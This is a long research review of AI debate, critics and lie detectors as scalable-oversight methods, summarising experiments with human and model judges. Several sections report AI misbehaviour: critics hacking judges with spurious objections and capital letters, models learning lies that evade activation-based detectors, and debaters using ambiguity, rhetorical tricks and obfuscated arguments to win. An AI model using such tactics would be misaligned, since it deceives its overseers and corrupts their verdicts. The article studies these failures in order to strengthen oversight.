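In early runs, the researchers didn't limit the length of the critiques. The critic wrote more and more, the judge sided with it on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

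The critic was not very honest even with a word limit. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on getting the judge to reject them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps the speaker had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt. Developers would keep only the speaker after training, so they could tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the speaker learned to give correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton were still disappointed by the critic's behaviour, which included writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project with easier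 problems, in which the speaker became more accurate but the critic's spurious objections made judge hacking worse.

Even a critic that knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

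### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. It could probably no longer solve the problems itself, so it had to depend more on the debate. Its reliability fell fastest with the speaker alone, more slowly with a critic, and slowest with both a critic and a rebuttal. Accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a speaker nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge produced with a critic. In preliminary tests, the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal.

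This is encouraging for scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the model by design. But the debates were poor. The critic often bluffed about nonexistent mistakes, and the speaker responded with accusations and emphatic formatting. The weakened judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it saw a rebuttal, but the researchers don't fully understand why debate protects a judge.

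In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the speaker to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, both with and without a critic. They call this a relatively mild test because they only told the speaker to misbehave. A model that had learned to misbehave during training might be harder to correct.

### From model judges to people

Researchers use model judges because this kind of training needs far more verdicts than people could give. The results do carry over to RLHF in one respect, since the model there also trains against a fixed judge. That judge is the reward model, which keeps making the same mistakes until developers collect new ratings and retrain it.

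We can learn much less from a model judge about which mistakes people would make. A human rater would probably become suspicious after seeing the same irrelevant text in ten solutions, let alone in 90% of them. Kenton's judge assessed each solution without memory of the others. On the other hand, it wasn't affected by fatigue or by a three-minute limit on reading a long story. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for judges, because each problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges in more subjective areas to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

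Wen and colleagues provide the missing human evidence only in part. Their models trained against crude substitutes for people and went on to fool real people, so what works on a substitute can work on a person. But the flaws in their training make it hard to know how often this would happen with a good reward. An experiment that combined Kenton's training with Wen's human evaluators would be much more informative than either. (Human judges have taken part in debates, but mostly with debaters that nobody had trained against them for long.)

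Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it, however intelligent the source. They expect people in future training to write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. People wouldn't judge individual answers, partly because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). This would reduce the training pressure on human judgement, but people would still make mistakes. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's work are people too, and the model may mislead them in the same way.

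### Giving raters a lie detector

A developer can also try to warn raters about deceptive answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their lie detector was a simple statistical classifier that used a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, to estimate whether an answer was deceptive. They trained it on a small set of answers labelled truthful or deceptive.

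The lies in the data contradicted information the model had been given. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened recently. The system's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

A fixed rule rated these answers in place of people, simulating a cheap rater and an expensive one. If the detector missed a lie, the cheap rater preferred the lie to the truth 73% of the time. If the detector flagged it, the expensive rater preferred the lie only about 12% of the time. Training therefore still favored lies that the detector missed.

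The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught and how freely the model could explore. One training method had the model try several answers to each question and learn which scored best. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained this way lied more than 85% of the time. They became mostly honest when the detector caught over 90%, or when a strong enough penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with another method, which used only fixed pairs of answers, had less opportunity to discover what the detector missed. They lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

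*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exploratory training on larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during rating, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters, but 14% from one with 405 billion. To compare models fairly, the researchers counted these lies with the detector at one fixed setting, different from the one used in training.

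The trend is promising, but better detection explains only part of it, because larger models lied less even before reinforcement learning began. The largest model still gave an undetected deceptive answer about one time in seven, and the researchers ran few experiments at that size.

The detector also worked badly on data unlike its training data. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the task wrongly flagged 1.9% of truthful answers from Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Detectors trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged 43 to 67%, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues. For Llama, Meta's family of models, false alarms rose from 0.3% to between 3.7 and 14%. Undetected lies stayed at similar levels when the training dataset differed, so the main drawback was false alarms.

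Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1.9% of truthful answers raises about 17 false alarms. If it wrongly flags 43% of truthful answers, it raises 387 false alarms, about four-fifths of all its warnings. Developers would then have to pay experts to review nearly half the answers. They could instead reject everything the detector flags, which worked about as well in these experiments, but they would then often penalize truthful answers as much as lies.

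Human raters might respond to the detector in ways that the fixed rule didn't. They would probably start to ignore its warnings with so many false alarms. If false alarms were rare, they might check unflagged answers less carefully, much as Jain's raters relied too heavily on an assistant's verdict.

A lie detector may also miss misleading answers that don't involve lying. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models after RLHF, and it did little better than chance, although it had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Perhaps it did poorly because their models had learned to write convincing mistakes without representing them internally as false.

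## Whether debate between AIs leads human judges to the right answer

In a debate, each AI has an incentive to point out its opponent's lies, so the human judge only has to decide which side has the better case. A lie detector instead looks for signs of deception inside a model. For debate to help with oversight, judges must reach the right answer more often with a debate than without one, even when both sides argue well. Debate must also keep helping as AIs improve. If judges did worse as debaters became more persuasive, it would fail when developers most needed it.

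In most experiments, researchers give one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Every mistake the judge makes is then an approval of a wrong answer, so a rise in false approvals always lowers accuracy, unlike in the earlier worked example. But how good debate looks still depends on what researchers compare it with. Consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time and can leave judges worse off than no help. Beating an unaided judge is harder and more informative.

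### Debates about a hidden text

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for right and wrong answers to hard questions about long stories, first in one turn and then in two. Reading both sides did not make judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues let skilled human debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate helped. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues review these experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper.

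Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AIs helped judges reach the right answer. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for three rounds about a question on it. The judges never saw the story, but a program marked every quotation that matched it word for word, and judges were told to trust only those. A consultant, arguing alone, could use as many words as the two debaters together. The 21 human judges had practised for several weeks. The researchers had picked them from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

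| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories answer about 89% of the dataset's hard questions correctly. With debate, judges who hadn't read the stories came close to that level. But Khan and colleagues kept only the clearest questions, on which people who had read the stories would probably score higher. The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct.

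Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. Judges most often picked the wrong answer because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations. Better debaters might therefore have produced better verdicts, and the researchers tested this.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

To get debaters of different strengths, Khan and colleagues used four models and had some of them write up to 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which hadn't read the story, kept the version it found most persuasive, and nothing in the process selected arguments for being true. The resulting 20 debaters competed in a tournament, and the researchers rated them on the Elo scale used in chess.

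Each debater received a rating C for arguing the right answer and a rating W for arguing the wrong one. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge should pick the right answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^((W − C)/400)), which is 64% if C is 100 points above W and 76% if it is 200 points above. Because only the gap between the ratings matters, a debater could become far more persuasive on both sides without changing the judge's accuracy. In the tournament, the gap grew as the debaters improved, so the more persuasive ones led the judge to the right answer more often.

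Consultants had the opposite effect. Persuasion can improve a judge's accuracy in consultancy only if it helps right consultants more than wrong ones, and in this experiment it helped the wrong ones more. Suppose, for example, that a judge accepts 80% of right consultants and 50% of wrong ones. Since consultants are wrong half the time, the judge is right 65% of the time. If more skilful consultants raise those rates to 90% and 70%, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. If the judge always accepted the consultant's answer, accuracy would be 50%.

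Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because developers had already trained these models to be honest. The models started out good at arguing for right answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, the same selection also improves the reply to a wrong argument, and the honest side can support that reply with a quotation.

Much of this depends on the judge being able to verify quotations. Khan and colleagues concede that otherwise a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't find out. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also applies much weaker optimization pressure than the training in the last section.

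### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the text from the judge leaves open what debate adds when the judge already has all the information. Kenton and colleagues studied this in 2024 with nine sets of questions, some about hidden articles and others about mathematics, code, logic, science or images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones rather than people.

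Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the article was hidden from the judge, and even then it did not help the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate. On the text questions with nothing hidden, one of the weaker judges gained a little from debate, another showed no clear gain, and the weakest did better alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better alone than when it judged debates between copies of itself.

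This suggests that debaters in the earlier experiments helped largely by finding the right passages. That is useful, because overseers often won't have time to read everything, but less useful than helping them follow reasoning that is beyond them. Stronger debaters also made less difference on the other tasks, where they raised accuracy only a little. The advantage of arguing for the truth grew with debaters' skill only when there was an article hidden from the judge.

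Kenton and colleagues also tested models that argue for the answer they believe, which is closer to how developers would use them. A consultant arguing alone convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more wrong answers but also more right ones. This lowered their overall accuracy on the hidden-article questions, because the model was right on 88% of them. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid approving wrong answers might still prefer debate.

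### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had many opinions, COVID-19. They screened 650 online workers and recruited 34 with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The judges could question the AI systems, which had reference sources to cite. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

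| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The paper's abstract reports larger gains for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7), but these figures are debate's advantage over consultancy. The advantage among sceptics is small enough to be chance, and the one among mainstream judges is large mostly because consultancy made them less accurate.

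The session counts show that consultants increased judges' agreement with right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges held that answer 62% of the time beforehand and 84% afterwards. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the share holding it rose from 39% to 63%. A judge's agreement with the consultant was therefore weaker evidence that the consultant was right after the judge had heard the argument than before. About half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong one.

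Rahman and colleagues also measured how well the judges' confidence matched their results, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have done better by stating 50% every time. They were still overconfident after debate.

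The experiment is a weaker test of prejudice than it seems, because sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges. Their general views on COVID-19 can't have misled them much about these particular claims. To find out whether debate overcomes a false belief, researchers need questions on which that belief leads people to the wrong answer.

### 507 people and ten technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that many people don't know about, such as nuclear fusion in laboratories and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first said whether the development existed, then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. The false statement fitted the belief that the development didn't exist.

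For example, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false alternative is that the government funded exploratory research and later concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who has never heard of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, will probably find the false statement more believable.

Participants chose an answer and gave their confidence, went through one debate or one consultancy, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued all sides, and debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. Three groups read a debate before answering again. Two of these then discussed it with others, but the table shows their answers before the discussion.

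| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Corrected a mistake | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

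The paper's main result, in the first row, is a gain of 16 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also the most favorable result among the three debate groups. Across all three groups, the 324 people who read a debate went from about 48% right to 59%, and this gain of about 11 points is probably a better estimate of the effect.

The last two columns are better evidence for debate than the accuracy figures. A group that starts below 50% on a two-option question can improve by guessing again, but guessing would also make many people give up right answers. Across the three debate groups, 35% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, while 16% of those who were right switched away from it. In consultancy the figures were 41% and 44%. The consultant changed more minds than the debaters, but people who were right switched about as often as people who were wrong. Average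 confidence in consultancy rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The comparison with consultancy is less certain because the first debate group started ten points lower. With so few people, the difference between its final accuracy of 57.6% and the consultancy group's 48.8% could be due to chance. The difference in how people changed their minds is more convincing.

People who began with the false general belief improved a lot, from 20% to 44% in the first group, but they stayed below half in all three groups. On a question where most judges share such a belief, a majority would still approve the wrong answer after reading a good argument against it.

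Carro and colleagues gave another 89 people a debate on one statement and then asked about a different statement on the same technology. If a debate had convinced someone that supersonic airliners existed, they should also do better on a question about a supersonic crash in 2000. Their accuracy on the second statement was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but with only 89 people, 58.4% could be the result of guessing.

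### Several judges

The researchers also tried to improve accuracy by combining judges' votes. After the experiment, they sorted 216 of the people who had read debates into 72 groups of three. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%, the highest accuracy in the study.

Most of that improvement comes from the debates, not the voting. Three independent people who are each right 59% of the time will produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which matches the observed result. Voting also did not correct beliefs that most members of a group shared. With weighted votes, groups were right 86% of the time when most members had started from the true general belief, and 44% of the time otherwise.

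Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. When groups of two to four people discussed the question in a chat room for up to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Confidence was more useful for filtering verdicts than for reaching more of them. Among the pooled debate readers, those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. That is lower than the 94% in Khan's experiment, where the judges had weeks of practice and could rely on verified quotations.

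### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

In October 2026, the same month as Carro's results, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. This is a different group from the one that ran the quiz experiment with Claude. They asked 369 people to each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story, so the debaters first described the case, each choosing facts that suited their side, and then argued and replied. Neither could invent facts. Judges earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

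The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in most of the debates to exploit a known weakness in human judgement:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts in its opening statement, since people tend to judge later information by what they heard first.
- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words and adds an extra supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic terms that add no substance.
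- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

The side that used a trick was the honest one in half of these debates. Judges named the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker used a trick, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that gap, 8.6 points, is the average effect of a trick, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but there were too few judges to establish any one of them.

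Two details make the result harder to interpret. First, the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the trick had swayed at least one of six language models and backfired with none, so they tested only tricks that had already had some success. Second, in the debates without tricks, 71% of judges named the first speaker's suspect. Tricks by the first speaker did not raise that share, and the whole effect came from second speakers. Only 72 people read the debates without tricks, so this may be due to chance.

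Noticing the trick didn't protect judges much. When asked afterwards, 88 of the 297 judges who had read a manipulated debate could say which side was biased. They sided with it less often than the others (48% versus 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. This would happen if they simply marked down the side with the suspicious style, because that side was telling the truth half the time. Experience of judging debates didn't help either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

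### Which stories and which reasons

Judges named the right culprit only about 51% of the time, both with and without tricks. Accuracy differed greatly between the four stories, as shown below for the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Judges who named the culprit |
|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | 51% |
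| *The Missing Briefcase* | 29% |

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, and they attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, and the honest side spoke first in debates about the two stories on which judges did best. Those stories may have been easier, and with only two stories for each order, there is no way to tell whether order or difficulty explains the difference.

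The judges' explanations hint at what good judges do. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Nearly all the difference comes from *The Diamond Necklace*. In that story, a guest's pointed heels left marks in the carpet near the stolen necklace, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 named the right guest. Only 2 of the 13 who looked at who had the opportunity did so, because many of them thought of the colonel's pockets.

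In the story about the quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and in the two hard stories hardly any judges mentioned physical evidence. A checklist telling judges to look for it would therefore have helped with only one of the four stories. It also wouldn't have protected them from the tricks, since judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater as often as the others did. All nine judges who based their verdict on a contradiction were right, but they all had the easiest story.

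### Reconciling the two October papers

The two papers' results don't contradict each other, although one presents debate as a promising way for people to oversee AI and the other calls it compromised. The papers address different questions, and the debates they studied did not work the same way.

Carro's debaters argued about the real world, so an honest debater could mention facts that many readers would have known, such as that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater was also unusually constrained. To stop the two sides from drifting toward the same position, the researchers made each debater stick to a general claim, so the dishonest one had to keep insisting that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Without this rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about American policy. Carro's results may therefore overstate how well people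 would do against a dishonest debater that could choose what to lie about.

Liu's debaters had the same clues and couldn't lie about them. Debate's supposed strength is that an opponent can expose false claims, but here the dishonest side could only offer misleading interpretations of true ones. Banning lies removed the dishonest side's most obvious tactic and also the honest side's best reply. The judge was in the same position as the strawberry rater, with true statements on both sides.

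The baselines differ too. Carro and colleagues recorded each person's answer before the debate and included a consultancy group. Liu and colleagues did neither, so their experiment can't show whether debate helped or harmed anyone. People who knew nothing about the case would have been right about half the time by guessing, so on average the judges seem to have learned very little from these debates. But the average covers only four stories, with results ranging from 29% to 72%, and could have been quite different with another four.

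Carro's paper supports the claim that ordinary people who read both sides of a factual question correct more mistakes than they pick up, but it doesn't show that they become reliable, because 59% is a poor score on a two-option question. Liu's paper supports the claim that an opponent's reply doesn't cancel out a rhetorical trick. That isn't a reason to prefer another method, since a consultant could use the same tricks unopposed.

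The two effects are similar in size, which is concerning. If tricks worked as well in Carro's debates as in Liu's, and only the dishonest side used them, accuracy would drop from about 59% to 50%. Training would probably teach both sides any trick that works. The tricks might then cancel out, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

### Weaker results with model judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Three other commercial models barely changed. Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

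The training data for most of these model judges probably included the facts, so a debate could give them little new information. All five commercial models still ended up more accurate than the human judges. Debate improved human verdicts more than model verdicts here, but a developer choosing a judge for these questions would pick a model over a person.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a general belief about each technology, true in half the runs and false in the other half, to imitate people who start out right or wrong. Averaged over both halves, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to compare with the human ones because the instructions told a model both to answer from its assigned point of view and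 to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

Model judges tended to conform when they deliberated in groups. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved their accuracy from 58% to 64% by deliberating, but those judges also had different personas, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped.

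Rahman and colleagues' 2025 results were more favourable to model judges. GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates as accurately as people did, at about 70%, and reached 78.5% when it had a persona based on one of the human judges and the debaters knew that persona. Replacing human judges with a model can therefore make debate look better or worse than it would with people, and no simple correction works for both experiments.

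### When a critic helps a weak judge

One reason for the mixed results may be that the debaters sometimes know no more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the exchange, and judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

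They tried five pairs of models and scored the judges on how well they identified right and wrong solutions, weighting the two equally. A critic improved the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, though in one of these the gain was only 7 points with simpler instructions. In the other two pairs it made no difference. Where the critic helped, the judge's false approval rate, which matters most for oversight, fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before.

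In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critique instead of just repeating it. Neither was true of the unsuccessful pairs, where the judge checked the solution much less after receiving a critique. Jain's raters over-relied on an assistant's verdict in the same way.

Elasky and colleagues propose that developers test for both conditions before they rely on a critic. The test would take few resources, and so would the method, because a single critique produced nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing. But the study covered only five pairs of models, and the successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability may explain the result. Moreover, a judge can check a critique of code by running the critic's example to see whether the program fails, but has much less to check when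 a critic calls a policy argument one-sided.

### When a little checking makes things worse

Judges who can check only some claims can do worse than judges who check none. In a small experiment in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, debated questions about the politics and history of invented countries. The judge could not read the description of the country, but could submit a limited number of the debaters' claims to another model, which looked them up and answered yes, no, or not addressed. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

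| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checking anything, so the dishonest debater can't have been very good. Checking might have been more valuable against a better liar. Still, a few checks made both judges less accurate.

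A misleading "no" from the checking model usually caused the larger judge's new mistakes. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment and no dispute, but the checking model answered no, and the judge stopped trusting the honest debater. This is partly a fault in the experiment, although human judges also use fact-checkers and search engines that misread questions.

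The smaller judge more often asked whether a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater was correct. On learning that it was, the judge took this as support for the whole argument. People in Recchia's experiment may have made the same mistake when they checked wrong answers online.

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, though the sample was only 39 debates. The harm came from having to choose which one or two claims in a long exchange to check.

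## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An unbiased judge who correctly assesses every claim they check can still approve a wrong answer if the argument for it is too long to check in full and neither debater knows where it goes wrong. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified the problem while trying to make debates between people harder to win by cheating.

### Physics problems and slippery words

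The work began at OpenAI in late 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces the amount of water it will melt into. Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers to a judge who didn't understand it.

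At first the debaters could write what they liked. The dishonest ones dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and changed the subject. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The researchers therefore had each debater support an answer with a few short claims, to which the other raised objections. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

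Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning protected the step the opponent challenged, and the opponent had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

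The researchers responded to this by adding cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent made a statement. The copy has no record of which step was attacked later, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A person can't be copied, so one proposed substitute was a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

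The researchers thought cross-examination helped, though their evidence is examples rather than a measured success rate. It works because a dishonest debater has to settle on one meaning, but it doesn't help against a debater who really doesn't know which of their own claims is false.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Barnes noticed this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side argued that without friction the distances must be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

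In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called such arguments obfuscated. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. They also gave a recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

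Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion F by claiming both A and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false, so exactly one of the two claims is wrong, and nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements with even odds of being true. The number of claims doubles each round, so after seven rounds there are 128, only one of which is false. A judge would be suspicious if A were about some distant digit of pi, so a skilful debater picks statements that sound relevant.

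If an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which, a judge with time to check five steps will find the flaw 5% of the time. A judge who first gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound and found nothing wrong with five steps should raise that estimate only to about 51%.

The honest opponent can say that some step must be wrong but can't say which, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will approve all the sound ones and 95% of the flawed ones, while a judge who rejects every argument of this length will also reject the sound ones.

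Honest debaters can't always avoid long arguments. Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for some of the physics problems and reached about 30 claims before they were halfway through. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater on it, which the researchers considered unreasonable.

The prime-counting debate described earlier avoids the problem only because the opponent can tell which half of the range has the wrong count. Barnes and colleagues imagined debaters who can count exactly over short ranges but have to estimate over long ones. If the dishonest debater overstates the total by eight, they can add about four to each half, which may be too little for the opponent to notice. The opponent has to guess which half to dispute, and each further split halves the excess again, to two and then to one. After a few more guesses,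 the debaters reach a range short enough to count, where the dishonest debater's figure is probably correct.

Irving and colleagues' theorem about PSPACE doesn't rule out arguments whose flaw nobody can find, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be short or still hold if a few steps are wrong. For example, if a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are false, a judge who checks five steps at random will find a false one in at least 68% of the cases where it fails.

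It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would come up outside these experiments. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Prover-estimator debate

One remedy is to have debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that do this while requiring only a manageable amount of computation from an honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the full argument can be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

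Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the idea of exploring only part of the argument, but no longer required the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The original theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

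1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The more probability the estimator puts on the prover's answer, the larger the prover's starting reward, which is small in any case.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover then breaks the claim into a few sub-claims, with an agreed rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if most of these are true".
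3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Applying the rule to these probabilities gives a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover on average gains the difference, multiplied by a weight. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that sub-claim.
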